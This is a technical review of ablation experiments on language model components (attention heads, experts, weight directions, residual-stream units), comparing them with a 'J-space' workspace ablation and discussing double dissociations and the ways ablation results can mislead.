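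The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. DeepSeek V2 Lite sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, and the most synergistic experts were also in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, a smaller model, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then ablated heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic. In all four models tested, this changed next-token probabilities more than ablating them in random order did. In a separate experiment, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads. This lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, much more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

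*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* calls the core causally necessary. The noise experiment supports this for mathematics, but it doesn't show that the core matters more for mathematics than for routine text. The first experiment suggests routine prediction suffers too. A quarter of all heads is also a much larger part of a model than the 1% that Anthropic ablated.

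The control has a weakness that Anthropic's control avoids. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. Damage to the middle layers might especially harm mathematical performance, whichever heads it affects. Choosing random heads from the same layers would test this.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest why the damage might be selective. Other researchers have deleted middle layers with little loss of performance, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues think this is because those studies tested tasks that need little integration of information. If so, ablating the core should spare simple classification and harm mathematics. Running both kinds of task on the same ablated model would test this.

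### Heads that carry the task

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it outputs "late" without an instruction to give opposites. This is called few-shot learning, and it requires flexibility because the examples determine what the model must do.

Flexible processing might depend on two kinds of attention head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Function-vector heads produce an output that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding that output to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task even if that prompt contains no useful examples.

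In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

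They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score, which is about 20 heads each in the largest models. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and a typical induction head was at about the same percentile for function-vector score.

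This correlation strongly affected the ablation results. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Ablating either induction heads or function-vector heads did more harm than ablating random heads, and function-vector heads mattered more. But when they spared induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as much harm as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm.

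Earlier work had given induction heads the main role. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used a different measure, based on how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, they found the opposite pattern in models with more than 345 million parameters, where ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads. The gap narrowed in larger models.

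The older measure is a poor test of whether an ability survives, because it is a difference between two errors and can improve when the model gets worse. This makes the apparent double dissociation between the two measures hard to interpret. In an invented example, a model's average error is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a gain of 0.4 from the extra context. If an ablation raises the errors to 3.4 and 2.8, the model is worse at both positions, yet the gain rises to 0.6. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most other heads did raise this score, and gives a similar explanation.

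Heads can also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behavior, but no function-vector heads became induction heads.

### A double dissociation between two kinds of copying

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer double dissociation because it measures accuracy on every task. It proposes that a model can copy text either token by token or by transferring the meaning of a whole word.

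Feucht and colleagues found the heads for the second route using words that take several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They wrote some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and added "w", so the model should continue with "ax". In a second version, they changed the first half so that there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first version, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the second. If this made "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since "ax" comes two tokens after that position. They call these heads concept induction heads.

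To find token induction heads, they ran the same test with random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the very next token. Few of the top-ranked heads in this test were also top-ranked in the word test.

They then mean-ablated the top heads in each ranking, using averages over 1,024 documents. The tasks all had the same layout, a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and one version of the copying task used nonsense tokens. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

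| | Copy nonsense tokens | Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Copy English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads ablated | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Concept induction heads ablated | Little change | Large loss | Little change |

The first two columns show a double dissociation. Removing the token heads impairs copying nonsense much more than removing the concept heads does, and the reverse is true for translation. A difference in difficulty between the tasks therefore can't explain the results. The two ablations also serve as controls for each other because they remove the same number of heads.

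The third column is further evidence for two routes. A model can copy an English word by its tokens or by its meaning, so it should still succeed when only one set of heads is ablated. Ablating both sets at once would test this explanation, because the model should then fail to copy English words.

The models' mistakes also fit the theory. With 32 token induction heads ablated, about 3% of all its heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy exactly. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same purpose. General damage would be more likely to produce errors that changed the meaning.

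The separation is less complete in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. They also repeated the Llama-2-7b experiment with single-token words and found the same pattern, but weaker.

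Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese for the first word. When they instead transferred the outputs of function-vector heads between two translation prompts, the model kept the word and changed the language. A flexible task therefore needs both kinds of heads, since concept heads seem to carry the content the task operates on and function-vector heads the operation to perform.

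### Retrieval heads

The study of retrieval heads began with long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models to find it. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied. They counted a token as copied if the head attended to it more than to any other token when the model wrote it. In models from four families, only about 3–6% of heads copied more than a tenth of the sentence.

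Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on this test below 50 out of 100, while ablating random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently but invented an answer. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the ablation also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K and the exam questions of MMLU, the ablation lowered scores when the model wrote out its reasoning but had little effect when the model gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model writing out its reasoning has to keep retrieving information from the question and its earlier steps.

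This is almost the reverse of what the J-space ablation does:

| | J-space ablated (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Retrieval heads ablated (Mistral-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Find an answer in a text | Little or no loss | Clear loss |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | Smaller loss | Clear loss |
| GSM8K answered directly | Larger loss | Little or no loss |

A model that writes out its intermediate steps may therefore depend on attention heads that can find earlier results in the text, instead of on the J-space.

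The table compares two very different models, so it can't establish a double dissociation. A model as small as Mistral-7B may also solve few GSM8K problems without written steps, so its score may not have been able to fall much. Running both ablations on one model that can solve the problems with or without written steps would avoid both difficulties.

Later studies suggest that retrieval heads are less fixed than they first seemed. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked which heads were copying at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 copied at some point. Masking the heads that were copying at a given step did far more damage than masking a similar number chosen at random or from a fixed list. Part of this difference comes from the method, since Lin and colleagues let the model produce each token first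 and then masked the heads that had attended to it. But the result also suggests that ablating a fixed list of heads can underestimate how much a model depends on retrieval.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the original score counts only exact copying and could miss heads that retrieve information for a paraphrase or an inference.

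In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count the records of a certain kind in a long passage, a task that exact copying can't solve. They looked for heads that spread their attention over all the records just before the answer. Ablating 32 such heads changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, and ablating six changed Gemma's by 24.7%. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed the answers by 4.0% and 6.0%. Heads that gather information from a text can therefore matter for combining it as well as for repeating it.

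### Are these parts the same thing as the J-space?

None of these studies reports a measured overlap with the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* treats the synergistic core as a partial observation of the same structure. It also notes that a few heads carry function vectors at depths similar to those of the broadcast heads. But heads at similar depths can have unrelated functions.

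The measured overlaps are between different kinds of attention head. Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap slightly. Feucht and colleagues found a weak correlation between concept-head scores and function-vector-head scores, though in each of the two Llama models, one head ranked first on both.

Heads are components of the model and the J-space consists of activations, so no set of heads can be the J-space, but some heads may carry its content. Concept heads are good candidates because their outputs represent a word's meaning in a form that the model can express in several languages, and because ablating either them or the J-space damages translation. Function-vector heads are also plausible, since the J-lens found "doubled" during the arithmetic problem, which shows that the J-space can represent operations as well as the things they apply to. Token induction heads are the least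 likely, since they copy nonsense that has no meaning to represent.

The ten-dimensional subspace could overlap with the J-space directly, because both consist of patterns in the residual stream, but their depths don't match especially well. The signal for kinds of reasoning was strongest at roughly a quarter of the depth in Mistral and Llama, and between 40% and 60% in the other three models, whereas the J-space becomes meaningful at about 38% in Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could test for overlap by measuring whether a few J-lens vectors reconstruct each of the ten directions better than the same vectors do after a random rotation.

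Llama-2-7b would be a convenient model to start with when comparing heads, because researchers have already identified its induction, concept and function-vector heads. If its workspace layers cover the same share of the depth as Claude's, they contain about 540 heads, so taking the top 1% as broadcast heads would give about five. Five heads chosen at random from those layers would include, on average, fewer than 0.2 of the top 20 function-vector heads, so an overlap of even two would be unlikely to occur by chance.

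Different heads could carry the same content, so a low overlap would not prove that the concept heads and function-vector heads are unrelated to the J-space. A functional test would be to ablate the concept heads and then the function-vector heads, and count how many J-lens words disappear each time, as Anthropic did for its broadcast heads.

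## Which ablations spare reasoning and damage something else?

Ablating the J-space harms silent multi-step reasoning much more than routine tasks, possibly just because reasoning is more fragile. An ablation with the opposite effect, in the same model and on the same tasks, would rule out that explanation. Several research groups have found ablations that spare reasoning and harm memory or language. Most of this work predates the J-space experiments, and all of it uses other models.

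### Removing the weights that few texts need

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that a model uses to recite passages from its training data. They ranked parts of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss, or prediction error, bends upward as the weights move in a given direction.

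Reciting a memorized passage requires quite exact weights, so the curvature for that passage is high in some directions. But these directions differ from passage to passage. In a hypothetical example, one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for 999 other texts, while a second has 2 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 2. Low average curvature therefore marks weights that matter for few texts, even if they matter a lot for those few.

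The estimate of the average uses about 20 million tokens run through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. For each weight matrix W, these runs give the main directions v_j of the input vectors and the main directions u_i of the gradients at the output, which show how the loss responds to changes there. W can be written as a sum of components, each linking one v_j to one u_i. The curvature of a component is approximately λ_i × μ_j, where μ_j measures how large the inputs are along v_j and λ_i measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along u_i.

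The edit changed two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23 to 25. In each matrix, it kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. If the λ values were 3 and 1 and the μ values 4 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total of 20, so the edit would set the other three to zero.

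This is close to the reverse of the J-space ablation, which deletes representations that many computations share.

The edit nearly eliminated recitation. Given 64 tokens of a memorized training passage, the intact model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between) from 19.0 to 22.8.

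On other tasks, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score for logical reasoning, 93–99% for questions with a source text, 74–86% for facts without one, and 66–74% for mathematics. These are plain ratios, with no correction for guessing. The table gives some of the scores, along with those for a rival method that trains a mask over individual weights to remove a chosen set of passages:

| Task | Intact | Curvature edit | Trained mask |
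|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA without one | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

The mask is a useful control because it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, to 23.6, but harmed arithmetic and recall much less. General damage of that size therefore doesn't explain the curvature edit's effect on arithmetic and recall.

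The claim about logic needs more care because the intact model couldn't do some of the logic tasks. When it had to track three, five or seven objects that people kept swapping, it scored 35%, 20% and 15%, which is about chance, so unchanged scores on those tasks after ablation don't show that reasoning survived. The results for Boolean expressions and for a puzzle about who is lying (82.4% before ablation, 82.8% after) are much better evidence.

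The model wrote out its steps for Boolean expressions, at least. Written reasoning also survives the J-space ablation fairly well, so the two ablations may not have opposite effects on reasoning. Merullo and colleagues give no scores for two-hop prompts that the model answers without writing out its steps, where the J-space ablation does the most damage.

An earlier paper, *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), reported that simplifying chosen weight matrices by removing some of their components improved reasoning. Its method, singular value decomposition, ranks components by how much they contribute to the matrix, without using any text. Merullo and colleagues also tried this kind of truncation. In the 7B model, it suppressed recitation about as well as their own edit, leaving 17.5% of the quotations. In a 1B model, it left 39.6%, compared with 27.7% for their edit.

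An experiment on image classifiers suggests one way that deleting weights can raise a score. In the training data, 10% of the images had random wrong labels, which the model had to memorize. After the curvature edit, the share of these mislabeled images that got their memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share that got the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The model could already recognize most of these images, but the memorized labels overrode the correct ones. Something similar might explain the gain on Boolean expressions, though nobody has shown that it does.

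### Why arithmetic falls along with memory

The edit damaged mathematics even though it spared logic. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the intact one and correctly found 80 and 160, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, accuracy on computer science hardly changed (26.1% to 26.3%), but accuracy on mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. If guessing earns 10%, the model kept 43% of its above-chance accuracy on mathematics (5.8 of 13.4 points), compared with 68% without correcting for guessing.

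Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums as if they were facts, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms it needs for few texts. Either would have low average curvature, so the edit can't show which explanation is right. They confirmed that arithmetic problems activate the low-curvature components more strongly, relative to the high-curvature ones, than ordinary text does.

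The results for facts suggest that the edit removes what the model rarely uses, which is often memorized. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. Both kinds of fact are memorized in the everyday sense. The edit might therefore also remove a rarely used kind of reasoning.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

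Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a model reasons or recalls. They had GPT-4o rate MMLU-Pro questions from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning), split the questions into reasoning and recall groups by rating, and added other benchmarks to each group. The direction r is the average residual stream at the last token of the reasoning questions minus the average for the recall questions.

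They then added αr to the residual stream in one layer. A positive α pushes the model towards its usual state for reasoning questions, and a negative α pushes it towards its state for recall questions. Their paper defines an ablation of r, but the main experiments use this steering instead.

In all four models tested, a negative α improved accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro and lowered it on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems. The exception was a very small negative α, which helped slightly on GSM8K itself, perhaps because the models had seen some of its problems in training. A positive α improved accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems. General damage can't produce this pattern, because each sign of α helps one kind of task. But the pattern doesn't show that recall and reasoning use separate machinery, because a single setting that a model has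 to adjust for each question would give the same result.

The sizes of the gains are hard to interpret. With α tuned on separate validation questions, Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, while Mistral-7B improved only from 20.8% to 21.7%. The intact OLMo2-7B solved 11.5% of GSM8K problems, but Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5% for OLMo-2 7B. The test conditions must have lowered the model's score, perhaps because Hong and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens. In that case, steering might raise a score by changing how the model answers, without improving its reasoning.

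Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, raises a different doubt, that a direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones could mostly represent their topic. In Qwen3-0.6B, one direction separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the words in the questions reached 96%. The direction also differed in a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, where its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.45. Nabi did not steer the model, so these results don't explain why steering works in the larger ones.

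The two lines of work also differ on whether arithmetic counts as reasoning or recall. GSM8K scores fall when Hong and colleagues push a model towards recall, and they also fall when Merullo and colleagues delete the weights a model uses for recall. These results are compatible if a word problem needs both a plan and exact sums, as the sheep problem suggests. GSM8K is therefore a poor task for separating reasoning from memory.

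### Removing the language from a reasoning problem

A model that solves a mathematics problem in Thai has to represent both the problem and the fact that it is in Thai. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested whether the second representation gets in the way. They took 7,500 mathematics problems in translation and averaged the residual stream at the last token for each language. After subtracting what the languages had in common, they found the few directions along which the averages differed most. They then changed the residual stream h as follows:

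h′ = h − λP(h)

Here P(h) is the part of h that lies along the language directions. Setting λ to 1 would remove all of it. The researchers used values of up to 0.4 in the middle layers, so each application left at least 60% of P(h) in place. In the upper layers they used negative values, which strengthen P(h).

They tested ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in every model on all three benchmarks:

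| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Gain in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Solve school mathematics problems in 11 languages | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| XWinograd | Use common sense to fill a gap in a sentence, in 5 languages | 1.0 to 5.9 points |
| M-MMLU | Answer exam questions in 8 languages | 0.5 to 4.0 points |

Thirty gains out of thirty is not decisive evidence, because the researchers chose λ by searching for the best results over a range that included zero, which leaves the model unchanged. If they searched on the same questions they report, the chosen setting could hardly have done worse than the intact model. The smallest gains are also within the variation between runs. The paper gives two sets of MGSM results for Qwen-2.5-3B, with averages of 56.4% and 55.8% before the ablation and 58.5% and 59.0% after it. Repeating the search with random directions would show how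 much of the gain comes from removing language in particular.

Even so, the results make it unlikely that these models need the full language component to reason. Ablating it in the lower and middle layers improved accuracy and left the output language stable, but ablating it in the upper layers made the models increasingly answer in English, whatever the language of the question. With a strong ablation, QwQ-32B's share of Thai responses to Thai problems fell from about 90% to below 40%, while its accuracy rose by more than ten points. The researchers therefore strengthened the language component again in the upper layers.

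The larger gains may come simply from the switch to English, since these models have seen far more mathematics in English than in Thai. The switch can't explain all of the improvement, because in the main experiments Qwen-2.5-7B's MGSM score rose by 0.9 points even though it answered in the language of the question more often after the ablation (84% of the time, up from 80%).

### Units that respond to sentences

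Zhao and colleagues removed what distinguishes one language from another. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond to language of any kind. They applied a test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, giving models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words.

A unit here is one number in the residual stream at the output of one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. The researchers measured how much more active each unit was for sentences than for non-words. They then ablated the 0.125% to 1% of units with the largest statistical difference, or about 160 to 1,300 units in a model of this size.

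Ablating even 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, averaged over ten models, while ablating the same number of random units had very little effect. At 1%, some models could no longer write. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still finished the sentence correctly when random units were ablated. The random control matches the number of units but not the amount of activity removed, so it may be too weak.

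The study did not show that reasoning survives. It points out that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails at any task presented in words. Unlike such a model, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic.

A separate search for reasoning units compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic. Ablating such units, if they exist, should do more harm on harder mathematics problems, but this happened in only three of ten models. A similar search for units that track other people's beliefs succeeded in four.

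Ablating the language units did some of its worst damage to the grammar test CoLA and sentiment classification. Claude does both about as well as before when its J-space is ablated. This is only half of a double dissociation, and it compares different models. The other half would need a task that a model can do without its language units but not without its J-space. There is no such task, because a model without its language units can't read the question.

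### Is any pair a double dissociation?

The table compares these ablations with the J-space ablation. The last two rows come from Han and colleagues, who ablated neurons for one domain at a time. "Untested" means the researchers report no result for that kind of task.

| What the researchers changed | Logic or multi-step inference | Arithmetic problems | Facts from memory | Answers from a given text | Grammar and fluency |
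|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-space (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Near zero when silent | Large loss when silent, smaller with written steps | TriviaQA falls, MMLU survives | Survives | Survives |
| Low-curvature weights (OLMo-2 7B) | Logic mostly survives; silent two-hop prompts untested | Clear loss | Clear loss | Mostly survives | Small loss |
| Language directions (ten models) | Untested | Small gain | Small gain on M-MMLU | Untested | Answers shift to English if upper layers are included |
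| Language-selective units (ten models) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Severe loss |
| Recall–reasoning direction, pushed towards recall (four models) | Untested | Loss | Gain | Untested | Untested |
| Language neurons (six models) | Survives | Survives | Untested | Untested | Loss of 20 points |
| Formal-reasoning neurons (six models) | Large loss | Large loss | Untested | Untested | Survives |

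The two rows from Han and colleagues form the best double dissociation because both use the same models, tasks and method. The mistakes also fit this pattern, since models without the language neurons mostly reasoned correctly but made errors in grammar and word endings.

The method makes some of this separation almost inevitable, though. To ablate language neurons during an arithmetic task, the researchers gave them the values they would have had for a slightly different sum, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. The two prompts have the same grammar, so neurons that track grammar should have nearly the same values in both, and swapping those values should do little even if the model depends on the neurons. Zero ablation doesn't have this problem, and it gave a similar contrast between domains, so the separation is probably real.

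The curvature edit and the trained mask show another crossing, in which each does more damage to a different task. After correction for guessing, the edited model kept 40% of its score on multi-step arithmetic and 84% on adjective ordering, while the model with the mask kept 93% and 32%. Damage to a single shared resource could not produce this pattern. But these two tasks stand out from a list of 27, so luck may have exaggerated the gap. The mask may also do harm by spoofing, since it makes the model repeat the word "measure" when given a memorized passage.

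None of these ablations forms a true double dissociation with the J-space ablation, because nobody has run both on the same model. The most promising candidate is ablating Han and colleagues' language neurons, which harms grammar and spares reasoning, while ablating the J-space does the reverse. The curvature edit is a weaker candidate, even though it removes memory and spares logic. Both it and the J-space ablation reduce recall on TriviaQA and spare the ability to answer from a given text. Silent multi-step reasoning would distinguish the two, but nobody has tested the edited model on it.

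## When does an ablation result mislead?

The scores could mislead even if someone ran both the J-space ablation and its opposite on the same model. The model can fail a task because the ablation disturbed it in a way unrelated to the deleted content. It can also succeed after the ablation even though it normally uses that content for the task.

### Activations the model never normally produces

Spoofing, where the replacement value itself causes harm, is a common risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations away from their natural distribution. Such activations can trigger hidden circuits that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the resulting behavior may seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

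The length of an activation is a poor guide to how unusual it is. A better one is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers in an activation vary together:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the activation, μ is the average activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The activation (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0. Setting its first number to zero gives (0, 1), which is shorter but has a distance of 2.3, because the two numbers rarely differ this much. Mean ablation would give the same result, since the mean is zero.

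*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates this check. It flags any inserted activation with a distance above 2, and marks the result as suspect if the insertion also has at least a tenth of the effect under study. But the right cutoff depends on the number of dimensions. In a Gaussian distribution with 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary activation has a distance of about 64. Comparing ablated activations with unaltered ones from other text is safer.

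Optimal ablation, the method Li and Janson used to find the least harmful constant, tackles the problem from the other side. It replaces a part's output with the value

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X; a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Any constant deletes all the information that the part carried about the input. If one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must therefore come from spoofing. A random replacement can't do better than the best constant, because its expected harm is an average over constants.

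Li and Janson compared several ablation methods with a more careful one, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt with different names. Optimal ablation ranked components by importance almost the same way as this method (rank correlation 0.907), while zero ablation agreed with it much less (0.590).

Optimal ablation doesn't transfer directly to the J-space because J-space ablation deletes different directions at each position. A researcher could set the projection onto each J-lens vector to the fixed value that disturbs the model least on ordinary text, instead of setting it to zero.

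### The missing control

A matched control estimates how much harm comes from disturbing the model at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a random-direction control for two-hop prompts and ordinary text, but only over the medium range of layers. It reports none for the fourteen tasks or for the heavy ablation that brought silent multi-step reasoning close to zero.

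The random control probably also makes a much smaller change than the J-space ablation, which targets the most active vectors. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions account for an average of 10/5,000, or 0.2%, of the activation's squared length.

The study of experiential descriptions had much better size-matched controls. Anthropic's researchers drew comparison directions from several sources, including the model's activations on unrelated text and features from a sparse autoencoder. At each position, they chose the one or ten directions most closely aligned with the current activation and dampened the activation along them. In one version, they first removed the J-space component from every comparison direction.

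Running these controls on the fourteen tasks would be the most useful addition to the original experiment. If summarization and translation also collapsed under the controls, their collapse under the J-space ablation would be weak evidence that these tasks depend on the J-space in particular.

### Long answers and hard questions

A small loss of reliability can look like the loss of a whole ability when a task has many steps. Suppose that a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and that an ablation lowers this to 98%. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the scores are:

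| Steps | Intact | Ablated | Share of the intact score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 83% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 15% |

The ablation does the same damage per step in all three rows, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that it leaves short tasks intact and destroys a special ability to do long ones.

Errors that build up over a long output could account for part of the loss on the Caesar cipher, where one wrong letter can spoil an answer, and perhaps on sonnets. Such errors are a poor explanation for the loss on two-hop prompts, whose answers are usually a word or a number. This explanation also predicts the wrong result for GSM8K, where the ablated model did better when it wrote many more tokens.

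Differences in task difficulty can also mislead, even when every answer is one word long, and choosing tasks with equal scores before ablation doesn't solve this. A researcher could measure how fragile each task is by applying the matched control at several strengths. If a control that lowers translation by 30 points also lowers two-hop accuracy by 30, the two tasks are about equally fragile at that strength. If a J-space ablation then lowered one score by 10 points and the other by 90, difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

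### Choosing an answer or producing one

Multiple-choice tests can hide damage from an ablation because the model can guess correctly and because the right answer has few competitors. Subtracting the score expected from guessing corrects only for the first. Suppose an ablation adds noise to the scores the model gives to possible answers, so that each wrong answer has a 1% chance of outscoring the right one. If these comparisons are independent, the right answer beats three alternatives 97% of the time (0.99³) but beats 100 plausible alternatives only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The same noise could therefore barely lower accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, while greatly lowering it on TriviaQA, which is open-ended.

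The exemption for likely outputs could also protect the surviving tasks more directly, by keeping the ablation from deleting the concept that a task requires. In sentiment classification, "positive" and "negative" are probably both among the ten likeliest tokens when the model answers, so the ablation would leave both J-lens vectors in place at that position. But in the two-hop prompt about webs, the exemption protects "8" and usually not "spider", which the model needs to reach that answer.

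Asking the model to answer with an arbitrary code, such as "K" for positive, would make the exemption less likely to protect the verdict. But the model would then have to convert the verdict into a code, and it may need the J-space to do that. A cleaner test would keep the ordinary labels and lift the exemption only in the early workspace layers, so that the late layers keep the vectors the model needs to say the answer.

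### Later layers can hide the damage

A model may still perform a task after ablation even if it normally uses the ablated part for that task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

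McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the most likely token, which can make it look as though a backup has taken over after an ablation. Suppose that an attention layer adds 3 to the right answer's score, other parts add another 3, and a late MLP block then removes half of the total. The final score is 3, and it falls to 1.5 when the attention layer is ablated. The layer contributed 3, but ablating it lowers the final score by only 1.5 because the MLP block also removes 1.5 less.

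Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Part of it came from the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream.

Rescaling can overcorrect. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), where the first number measures support for the right answer. The vector's length is 5, so rescaling it to length one gives the right answer a value of 0.6. Ablating a head that contributed (1, 2) leaves (2, 2), and rescaling that vector raises the value to 0.71, even though the ablated head supported the right answer.

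*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) argues that layers immediately correct one another. If they also do this after an ablation, ablating a representation in a single layer would be especially likely to hide its role.

The J-space ablation guards against some compensation by covering a band of layers, but a concept could still return after the band, or the model could use information that never enters the J-space. Researchers can detect a returning concept by applying the J-lens to the layers just after the band. They can measure compensation more generally by running the ablated model with all later attention and MLP outputs held at their values from the intact model. The final residual stream then loses only what the ablated part added directly. If the output changes less when the later components run freely, those components are compensating.

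Duplicate information can also make a component look unimportant when it is ablated, even if the rest of the model does nothing to compensate. If two heads each carry the name needed for an answer, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both ruins the answer. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, so researchers need some reason to suspect a particular pair before they test it.

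### Content the ablation never reached

The failed "Tchaikovsky" swap was part of a wider pattern. Anthropic's researchers tested the J-lens on 126 prompts whose hidden intermediate was one to four tokens long. The J-lens was good at finding single-token intermediates, but its success fell sharply for longer ones. The whole-word directions did about equally well at every length. Swaps on a separate set of 112 concept pairs showed the same pattern.

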